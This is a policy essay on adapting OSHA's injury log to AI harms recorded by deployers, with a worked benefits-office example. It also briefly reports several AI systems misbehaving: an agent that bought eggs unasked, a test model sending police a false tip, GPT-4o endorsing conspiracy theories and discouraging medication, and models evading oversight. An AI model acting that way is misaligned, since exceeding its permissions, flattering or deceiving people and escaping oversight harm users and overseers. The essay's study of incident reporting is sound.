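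Colorado came closer to imposing a general reporting duty on deployers. Its 2024 AI law, in its original form, would have required them to notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a high-risk system had caused discrimination. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026 while they debated rewriting it. Some industry-specific rules also apply to deployers. For example, operators of driverless cars must report certain crashes to the federal road-safety regulator.

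Congress has no comparable law in force. U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run a voluntary programme and a national database for AI flaws, which are conditions that could lead to harm whether or not any has occurred. For actual incidents, NIST would only convene interested parties to consider a voluntary process. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, another bill, H.R. 9477, would require AI companies to report dangerous incidents, such as a model trying to evade human oversight, to the Commerce Department within seven days. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

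The White House has moved faster, though it too has focused on developers. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the White House's new AI task force declared in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. NIST and two security agencies then published voluntary practices for training and testing advanced AI agents. These define a "control incident" as a significant uninstructed action that breaches the operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. An entry in the 300 log, by contrast, starts with a person who has been hurt.

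### Adapting the log part by part

The comparison below is original, and so is the worked example after it.

The EU and state AI laws require urgent reports, as OSHA does, but they lack OSHA's broader injury log. Under a version for AI, deployers would log every case that met a severity test and urgently report only deaths, hospital admissions and similar harm. The Future Society's division between compulsory and voluntary reports would leave much real but less serious harm to voluntary reporting.

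The deadline for urgent reports needs a starting point. OSHA's starts when the employer learns of the event, which is fair to the employer but gives it no reason to look for events. In July 2026, an AI model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. An OSHA-style deadline would have started only when Anthropic detected the tip, so the weeks before then would not have counted against it.

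A closed severity list would improve consistency more than any other part of the log. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that exploited unclear federal requirements by denying that known problems were safety defects. They also cite a study of data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Under these laws, companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%. OSHA's list leaves less room for argument because it depends on events that produce records, such as a day off work or sutures. A deployer's list could include lost wages, a cancelled service, a wrongful arrest or medical treatment. "Violation of human rights", from the OECD definition, would be a bad entry because an office clerk can't decide whether one has occurred.

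OSHA's presumption of work-relatedness depends on where the injury happened. AI systems have no workplace, so a presumption for AI harm would have to depend on use instead. If a system's output formed part of a decision or action that harmed someone, the deployer would presume that the system contributed unless a listed exception applied. Human approval of the output would not rebut the presumption, just as a worker's own carelessness doesn't keep an injury off the 300 log. The deployer could then record the harm without knowing why the model failed, which it often cannot determine.

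An AI reporting rule could reuse the no-fault note at the start of Part 1904 almost word for word. But McGregor reports that companies avoid written records of AI harm because plaintiffs could obtain them, and the note alone would not keep those records out of court.

The annual summary would also work for AI deployers, with the number of decisions or users in place of hours worked. Its most useful effect might be that an executive would have to find out which AI systems the organisation uses and how staff record complaints about them before certifying that the summary is complete, even if it reported no cases.

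The injury log's access rules are harder to copy. Workers who read the names on a 300 log already know most of the people on it, but claimants, tenants and patients are strangers to one another, and a name on a benefits office's log would reveal that the person claims benefits. People affected by an AI system would need a right to see their own entry and to get a copy of the log without names. A legal aid group or tenants' association could have the kind of access that a union has to injury records.

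The small-employer exemption answers part of Thierer's objection about burden, but headcount is a poor measure of how much harm an AI system can do. A letting agency with eight staff might screen 20,000 applicants a year. An exemption based on the number of people subject to the system's decisions would fit better. OSHA's list of exempt industries would have to be dropped entirely. Banks' low injury rate may justify exempting them from recording workplace injuries, but it is no reason to exempt them from reporting wrongly refused loans. Exempt deployers could still be required to report deaths, as OSHA's smallest employers are.

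### A benefits office stops a payment

Suppose a county benefits office with 60 staff uses an AI system to compare claimants' declared income with payroll records. In February 2026 the system attributes another woman's wages to a claimant with a similar name. A caseworker accepts the match, and the claimant's $640 housing payment, due on 2 March, doesn't arrive. She calls the office on 12 March. The caseworker confirms the error on 16 March, and the office pays the claimant on 30 March.

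The office would first have to decide whether the matching tool is an AI system. Part 1904 requires no similar decision, since an injury counts whatever machine caused it. A vendor might describe the tool as ordinary database software, and an office that wanted a short log would have reason to agree. A rule covering any automated system that makes or recommends decisions about people would avoid this dispute, but it would also produce more entries.

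By the reasoning OSHA applies to temp workers, the office would record the case, because it runs the tool day to day. But the vendor may be the only one who knows which version was running or how close a match the tool required, so the rule would have to make vendors supply such details on request.

The presumption makes the tool's part in the harm easy to establish, because the caseworker relied on its match. It makes no difference that she could have spotted the mistake. A listed exception might apply if the match had resulted solely from the claimant mistyping her own Social Security number, but that exception would first have to be written.

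OSHA has no test for whether a harm was wrongful. A broken wrist is an injury no matter who was to blame, but stopping a payment is a wrongful harm only if the claimant was entitled to the money. The log therefore needs a finding of error. The office could treat its own correction, or a successful appeal, as that finding. It would then have learned of the case on 16 March, and under OSHA's seven-day limit the entry would be due by 23 March. An office that fought every appeal could delay its entries for months, so the rule might also require a provisional entry when a claimant files an appeal.

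The new-case test works with little change. If the claimant's April payment also fails because nobody removed the March error, the office updates the existing entry. If the tool makes the same false match in May, after the office has paid her in full, the office records the second stoppage as a new case.

Nothing on OSHA's severity list fits, because the claimant has missed no work and seen no doctor. Suppose the AI list included "an essential payment stopped or reduced for at least seven days after it was due". The office could check this against its payment records, much as an employer checks a treatment against the first-aid list. The seven-day threshold is arbitrary, and the office could avoid recording cases by rushing out payments on the sixth day. That would at least get the money to claimants sooner, whereas an employer who avoids recording an injury by talking a clinic out of sutures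 doesn't help the worker.

The finished entry would look like this:

| Field | Entry | Origin of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | 2026-014 | Form 300 |
| Person affected | Name held on a separate confidential list | OSHA's privacy rule, extended to everyone |
| System | Income-matching tool, with vendor and version | Invented |
| Date of harm | 2 March 2026 | Form 300 |
| Description | Tool attributed another person's wages to claimant; caseworker approved; housing payment stopped | Form 300 |
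| How the error was confirmed | Office's own review, 16 March | Invented |
| Outcome | Essential payment stopped for seven days or more | Invented |
| Days without payment | 27 | OSHA's day count, which starts the day after |

The office would first enter an estimated number of days and correct it once the money arrived. A second form, modelled on OSHA's Form 301, would contain a fuller account of the incident and the technical data that CSET recommends.

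All of this depends on the claimant calling. Many people who lose a payment never learn that software was involved, and automatic monitoring often fails to catch such errors. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The rule could also require benefits office staff to check the appeals files for overturned decisions that involved an AI system, so that these cases would be logged even if the claimant never mentioned AI.

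The case would not require an urgent report, since nobody died or was admitted to hospital. Even if the claimant had been admitted after running out of insulin she couldn't pay for, a rule like OSHA's might not require a report. OSHA's rule covers only admissions within twenty-four hours of the incident, and the effects of a missing payment can take weeks to appear. An AI rule would need a longer period and a way for the office to learn of the admission.

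In an EU country, once the high-risk rules apply, the same stoppage could count as a serious incident if it breached EU law protecting fundamental rights. The office would then have to notify the provider and the national authority immediately. If the office's lawyers concluded there was no such breach, Article 26 would not require the office to record the claimant's lost payment.

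## Where workplace injuries and AI harms differ

### People the deployer never meets

The benefits office learned of its error only because the claimant called. Employers are more likely to find out about injuries, because they know everyone on the payroll and a packer who breaks her wrist will miss her next shift. People harmed by AI may not know that it was involved. A rejected job applicant gets an email and may never learn that software ranked her. If a shop's cameras wrongly match a man's face to a shoplifter's, he may know only that a guard followed him around.

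*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting anyone affected by a particular AI system report a bad experience with it. An administrator would pool the reports over time, and certain patterns would trigger action. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider. In one hypothetical example, an activist group gathers reports from a bank's loan applicants. It finds that the bank's algorithm refuses financially healthy Black applicants more often than others, a pattern no applicant could have seen from a single refusal letter.

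Informal reporting by users worked in April 2025, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained online that the model encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But as Dai and colleagues point out, social media brings up only the kinds of problem that spread well there, and a post about a wrongly refused tenancy is unlikely to spread.

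Individual reports would fill part of the gap if people knew they had something to report. Deployers would have to tell people when an AI system had helped make a decision about them and where to complain, much as OSHA makes employers set up a procedure for reporting injuries. The log would still omit anyone who never learned of a decision, such as a job-seeker who never saw an advert because an algorithm didn't show it to them. An executive could honestly certify only that the log listed every harm the organisation had heard about.

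Public AI incident trackers currently rely heavily on the press. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched two of them for harm to US workers. The OECD's tracker, which sorts news stories automatically, had tagged 600 US incidents between January 2023 and August 2024 as affecting workers. They clustered in arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes drew heavy coverage, while construction and food had few or none. The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents by keyword, read the results and kept 57. A search for "compensation" returned 33 incidents, of which only 11 concerned labour. Ledford concluded that the trackers were not detailed and reliable enough to support policy on protecting workers.

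De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) analyzed a later version of the same database in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*. They used a language model to sort 1,256 incidents and classed 286, or 23%, as workplace incidents, compared with Ledford's 8%. The database had grown in the meantime, but much of the gap probably comes from different criteria. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues counted incidents that happened at work, while Ledford counted those in which AI had harmed or endangered workers. The 300 log misses many injuries, but its entries don't depend on journalists' interest.

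### Harm without a place or a time

OSHA's presumption that an injury is work-related applies only if an event or exposure at work is a discernible cause. OSHA (2016) explained this in a letter about a worker with an irritated eye who was unsure whether the trouble had begun at work. Nobody could identify a workplace event or exposure that had caused it.

Many automated decisions would be easy to log as individual cases. A refused loan, for example, has a date, a recipient and usually a stored output. Bias is harder to log this way. Suppose a hiring system reviews 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women, and puts forward 100 of the men and 60 of the women for interviews. At the men's rate, 40 more women would have had interviews, but nobody can say which 40 of the 940 rejected women they are. If the employer logs all 940, most of the entries will be wrong, but if it logs none, the harm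 goes unrecorded. The employer would need a separate table of outcomes by group, which is closer to an audit than to a log of cases.

With psychological harm, the victim is identifiable but the cause is uncertain. OSHA requires employers to record a mental illness only if the worker volunteers a professional's opinion. The same rule would leave an AI log nearly empty, because few people who become depressed after months of talking to a chatbot will send the company a psychologist's letter. Injury logs already record illnesses less reliably than broken arms, and AI deployers would probably record stopped payments much more reliably than depression.

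When cause is hard to establish, a reporting system can collect suspected harms first and leave the question of cause for later. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which Dai and colleagues use as a model, collects reports of health problems that follow a vaccination. Officials compare the number of reports with the number they would expect anyway, and investigate when a problem is reported too often after a particular vaccine, as myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) was after COVID-19 vaccines. A chatbot company could log suspected psychological harm in the same way. The expected number would be harder to estimate, because unhappy people may be more likely to confide in a chatbot in the first place. The reports would be useful as leads, but nobody should add them up and publish a rate.

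### What counts as one case

OSHA counts each injured worker separately, so if a boiler bursts and injures six workers badly enough to be recorded, the employer fills in six rows. Each case belongs on only one log. OSHA (2015) ruled out joint supervision of temporary workers for recordkeeping purposes, so that two companies can't both record a case or both omit it.

Sidhu and colleagues list the AI version of this as an open problem. They ask how to count harm from one model when it is spread across many people or separate deployments, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or several. Suppose forty letting agencies use a tenant-screening model that confuses people who have the same name, and together they wrongly refuse 3,000 applicants. Counting this as one incident would hide how many people were harmed, while counting it as 3,000 would hide that the refusals share a cause and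 need a very different remedy from 3,000 unrelated mistakes.

Both the refused applicants and the fault need to be counted, but the two counts could be kept in different places. Each agency would log the applicants it refused. The developer would open one record for the fault and give it a number, which the agencies would copy into their entries. OSHA's rule that each case goes on only one log would need a small change, because an applicant refused by three agencies has lost three flats and belongs on all three logs.

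Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that incident reports can't convey the size of a risk unless regulators also know how widely people use the model. An agency with 12 wrong refusals among 20,000 applicants has a rate of 0.6 per 1,000, while an agency with only 5 among 2,000 has a rate of 2.5 per 1,000 and is the greater concern. Bloomberg Government reported that AI incidents in the OECD's tracker rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025, but that increase could reflect more dangerous systems, more people using them, or more reporters writing about them.

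Hours worked make a good denominator for injury rates because employers already count them for payroll, and an hour means much the same in a bakery as in a sawmill. AI has no equivalent unit. Counting decisions would treat a film recommendation the same as a benefits decision. A chatbot company could divide its cases by users, conversations or messages, and would presumably prefer whichever gave the lowest rate. A regulator would have to fix the unit for each type of use, as aviation does with miles flown, a comparison McGregor drew for Bloomberg Government. The regulator could then compare the incident rates of two letting agencies, but AI could have no sensible counterpart to the national average for workplace injuries.

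### Lawsuits

In most of the US, workers' compensation insurance pays an injured worker's medical bills and part of the lost wages, regardless of fault. In return, the worker generally can't sue the employer for negligence. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that some recordable cases earn no compensation and some compensated cases are not recordable, but this arrangement still lowers an employer's legal risk from honest recording. An entry about a wet floor and a slipping ladder will rarely help the worker win a negligence suit, because the worker usually can't bring one. AI deployers have no such arrangement with their applicants, customers or tenants.

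McGregor thinks the legal danger is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 more lawsuits awaiting the outcome. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, has settled a case over a teenager's suicide. Plaintiffs could obtain companies' records, so the companies that best understand a failure have the most reason not to write it down. Many instead keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident records without mentioning harm. Wei and Heim cite similar behaviour elsewhere: firms that fear litigation may deliberately document less, and manufacturers have used protective orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public.

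Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, by contrast, told Bloomberg Government that a good reporting system reduces legal risk, because a company that has learned from incidents and made improvements can show that it acted reasonably. That is true of a company that fixes a fault after the second complaint, but one that logs forty complaints before acting has given a plaintiff the evidence needed to sue it. Few companies can be sure in advance how soon they will act.

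Legislators could make the records confidential or limit their use in court. Confidentiality is the weaker protection, since a court can order a company to hand over confidential documents. Limits on use directly address a company's fear that its records will be used against it in court. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. But these were individuals predicting their own behaviour, and companies may respond differently.

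The best-known success is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, the regulator mostly can't use the reports to punish anyone, and people have submitted more than two million since 1975. NASA also runs a railway version, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, so NASA's involvement was not enough on its own. Such legal protections are also rarer for compulsory reports. Of the 11 reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues compare, four protect reporters from civil liability, mainly for voluntary reports.

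Such a shield would disadvantage the people harmed. If the law kept the benefits office's log out of court, the claimant who lost her housing payment could not use it to show that the tool had made the same mistake before. Leaving reports unprotected may also make companies more careful. The data-breach study that Wei and Heim cite also found that compulsory reports to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by an average of 10.1%.

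A reasonable compromise would let courts and the person harmed see the basic entry (who was harmed, when, how and with what outcome) and protect only the later analysis of why the system failed. Deployers would probably still write less candidly about AI harms than employers do about workplace injuries. Legislators could go further and copy workers' compensation, creating a fund to pay people for listed AI harms and barring them from suing over those harms. Tenants and job applicants would then give up a legal right in exchange for payments whose amounts nobody has yet worked out.

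### Near misses and disasters

A deployer can have a very low incident rate and still be close to a catastrophe. Suppose a hospital's AI system makes 30,000 treatment recommendations in a year and none of them kills anyone. If the true risk were one death in every 10,000 recommendations, the hospital would still have about a 5% chance of a year with no deaths. Its log is therefore fairly good evidence that the risk is no higher than that, but little evidence of whether it is one in 20,000 or one in a million.

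Near misses are much more common than harmful events, so there is more to learn from them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. These figures depend on what hospital staff chose to report, and the proportions for AI may be quite different. Still, a log that used OSHA's severity test would leave out more than four-fifths of the incidents that hospital collected.

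Bloomberg Government mentions an AI agent that bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to check prices. No list of severe harms would include that purchase, but the same fault could be ruinous in an agent with access to a company's bank account. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses of this kind.

Adam Thierer objects that sweeping mandates are a burden and yield little useful information, an objection that would apply to making deployers log every near miss. He also told Bloomberg Government that reporting could lead to litigation, and that a proposal with that effect would be unlikely to become law. Gailmard and colleagues likewise argue that broad criteria overwhelm an agency with low-priority reports, so they would begin with compulsory reports of severe, narrowly defined events and leave the rest voluntary. They acknowledge that this could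 direct scarce resources towards more speculative harms, although existing harms such as bias also matter.

Thierer's objection is stronger against reporting than against recording, because entries that stay in a deployer's own log don't overwhelm anyone. It does apply to near misses, since a busy customer-service chatbot might make thousands of harmless errors a day. OSHA's rule on contaminated needlesticks suggests a solution, because it singles out one precisely described event. A similar list for AI could include "an agent spent money or deleted data without permission", even if someone reversed the action within minutes. Deployers could then share other near misses voluntarily and without penalty.

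An injury log like OSHA's would do little about the rarest and worst AI harms. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends a separate regime for AI incidents that threaten national security, modelled on those in civil aviation, nuclear power and biological research with possible military uses. AI providers would decide in advance which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency when one occurred. The main precedent OSHA offers for such a regime is its eight-hour deadline for reporting deaths.

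### Who knows the cause

An employer can inspect a ladder that slipped, but a letting agency can't inspect a tenant-screening model in the same way, because the developer holds the test results and the history of changes. The developer, however, may never hear about the refused applicants. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can see every sign of harm, since the signs are spread across developers, cloud providers and the businesses that build on their models.

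The cause of an AI harm may often lie with the developer. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues asked 202 workers and 197 developers what an AI system should be like for particular tasks (imaginative or practical, for example) and compared the answers with the systems described in incident reports. When a system differed from what workers wanted, the researchers attributed the mismatch to developers' design choices in 74% of cases. The developers surveyed had not necessarily built those systems, so the figure is better evidence of a common outlook among developers than of fault in any one incident. Still, it suggests that a log kept only by deployers would often record a harm but not its cause.

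OSHA faces a milder version of this with temporary workers. Its *Injury and Illness Recordkeeping Requirements* gives the example of a can manufacturer that supervises machine operators from a staffing agency, one of whom loses a finger in a badly guarded press. The manufacturer records the amputation and should also tell the agency. OSHA advises the two companies to set out in their contract how such notices will be given. A letting agency with eight staff is unlikely to get a large software company to agree to such a clause, so for AI the law would have to impose the duty to notify.

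Medical devices are a closer precedent. Manufacturers, importers and facilities that use the devices must all report problems to the Food and Drug Administration, according to Gailmard and colleagues. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the agency's central database. That figure doesn't show whether hospitals are telling the manufacturers, who then file, or telling nobody.

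For AI, each deployer could send its entries to the developer without names, and the developer would have to reply with a fault number or a reason for not opening a record. In the tenant-screening example, each agency has about 75 wrong refusals on average and might well blame its own data. The developer would receive all 3,000, so it could find the name-matching fault and warn agencies that had not yet noticed a problem. Because the developer would also have a motive to blame the agencies' data, a regulator would need the power to obtain both sets of records.
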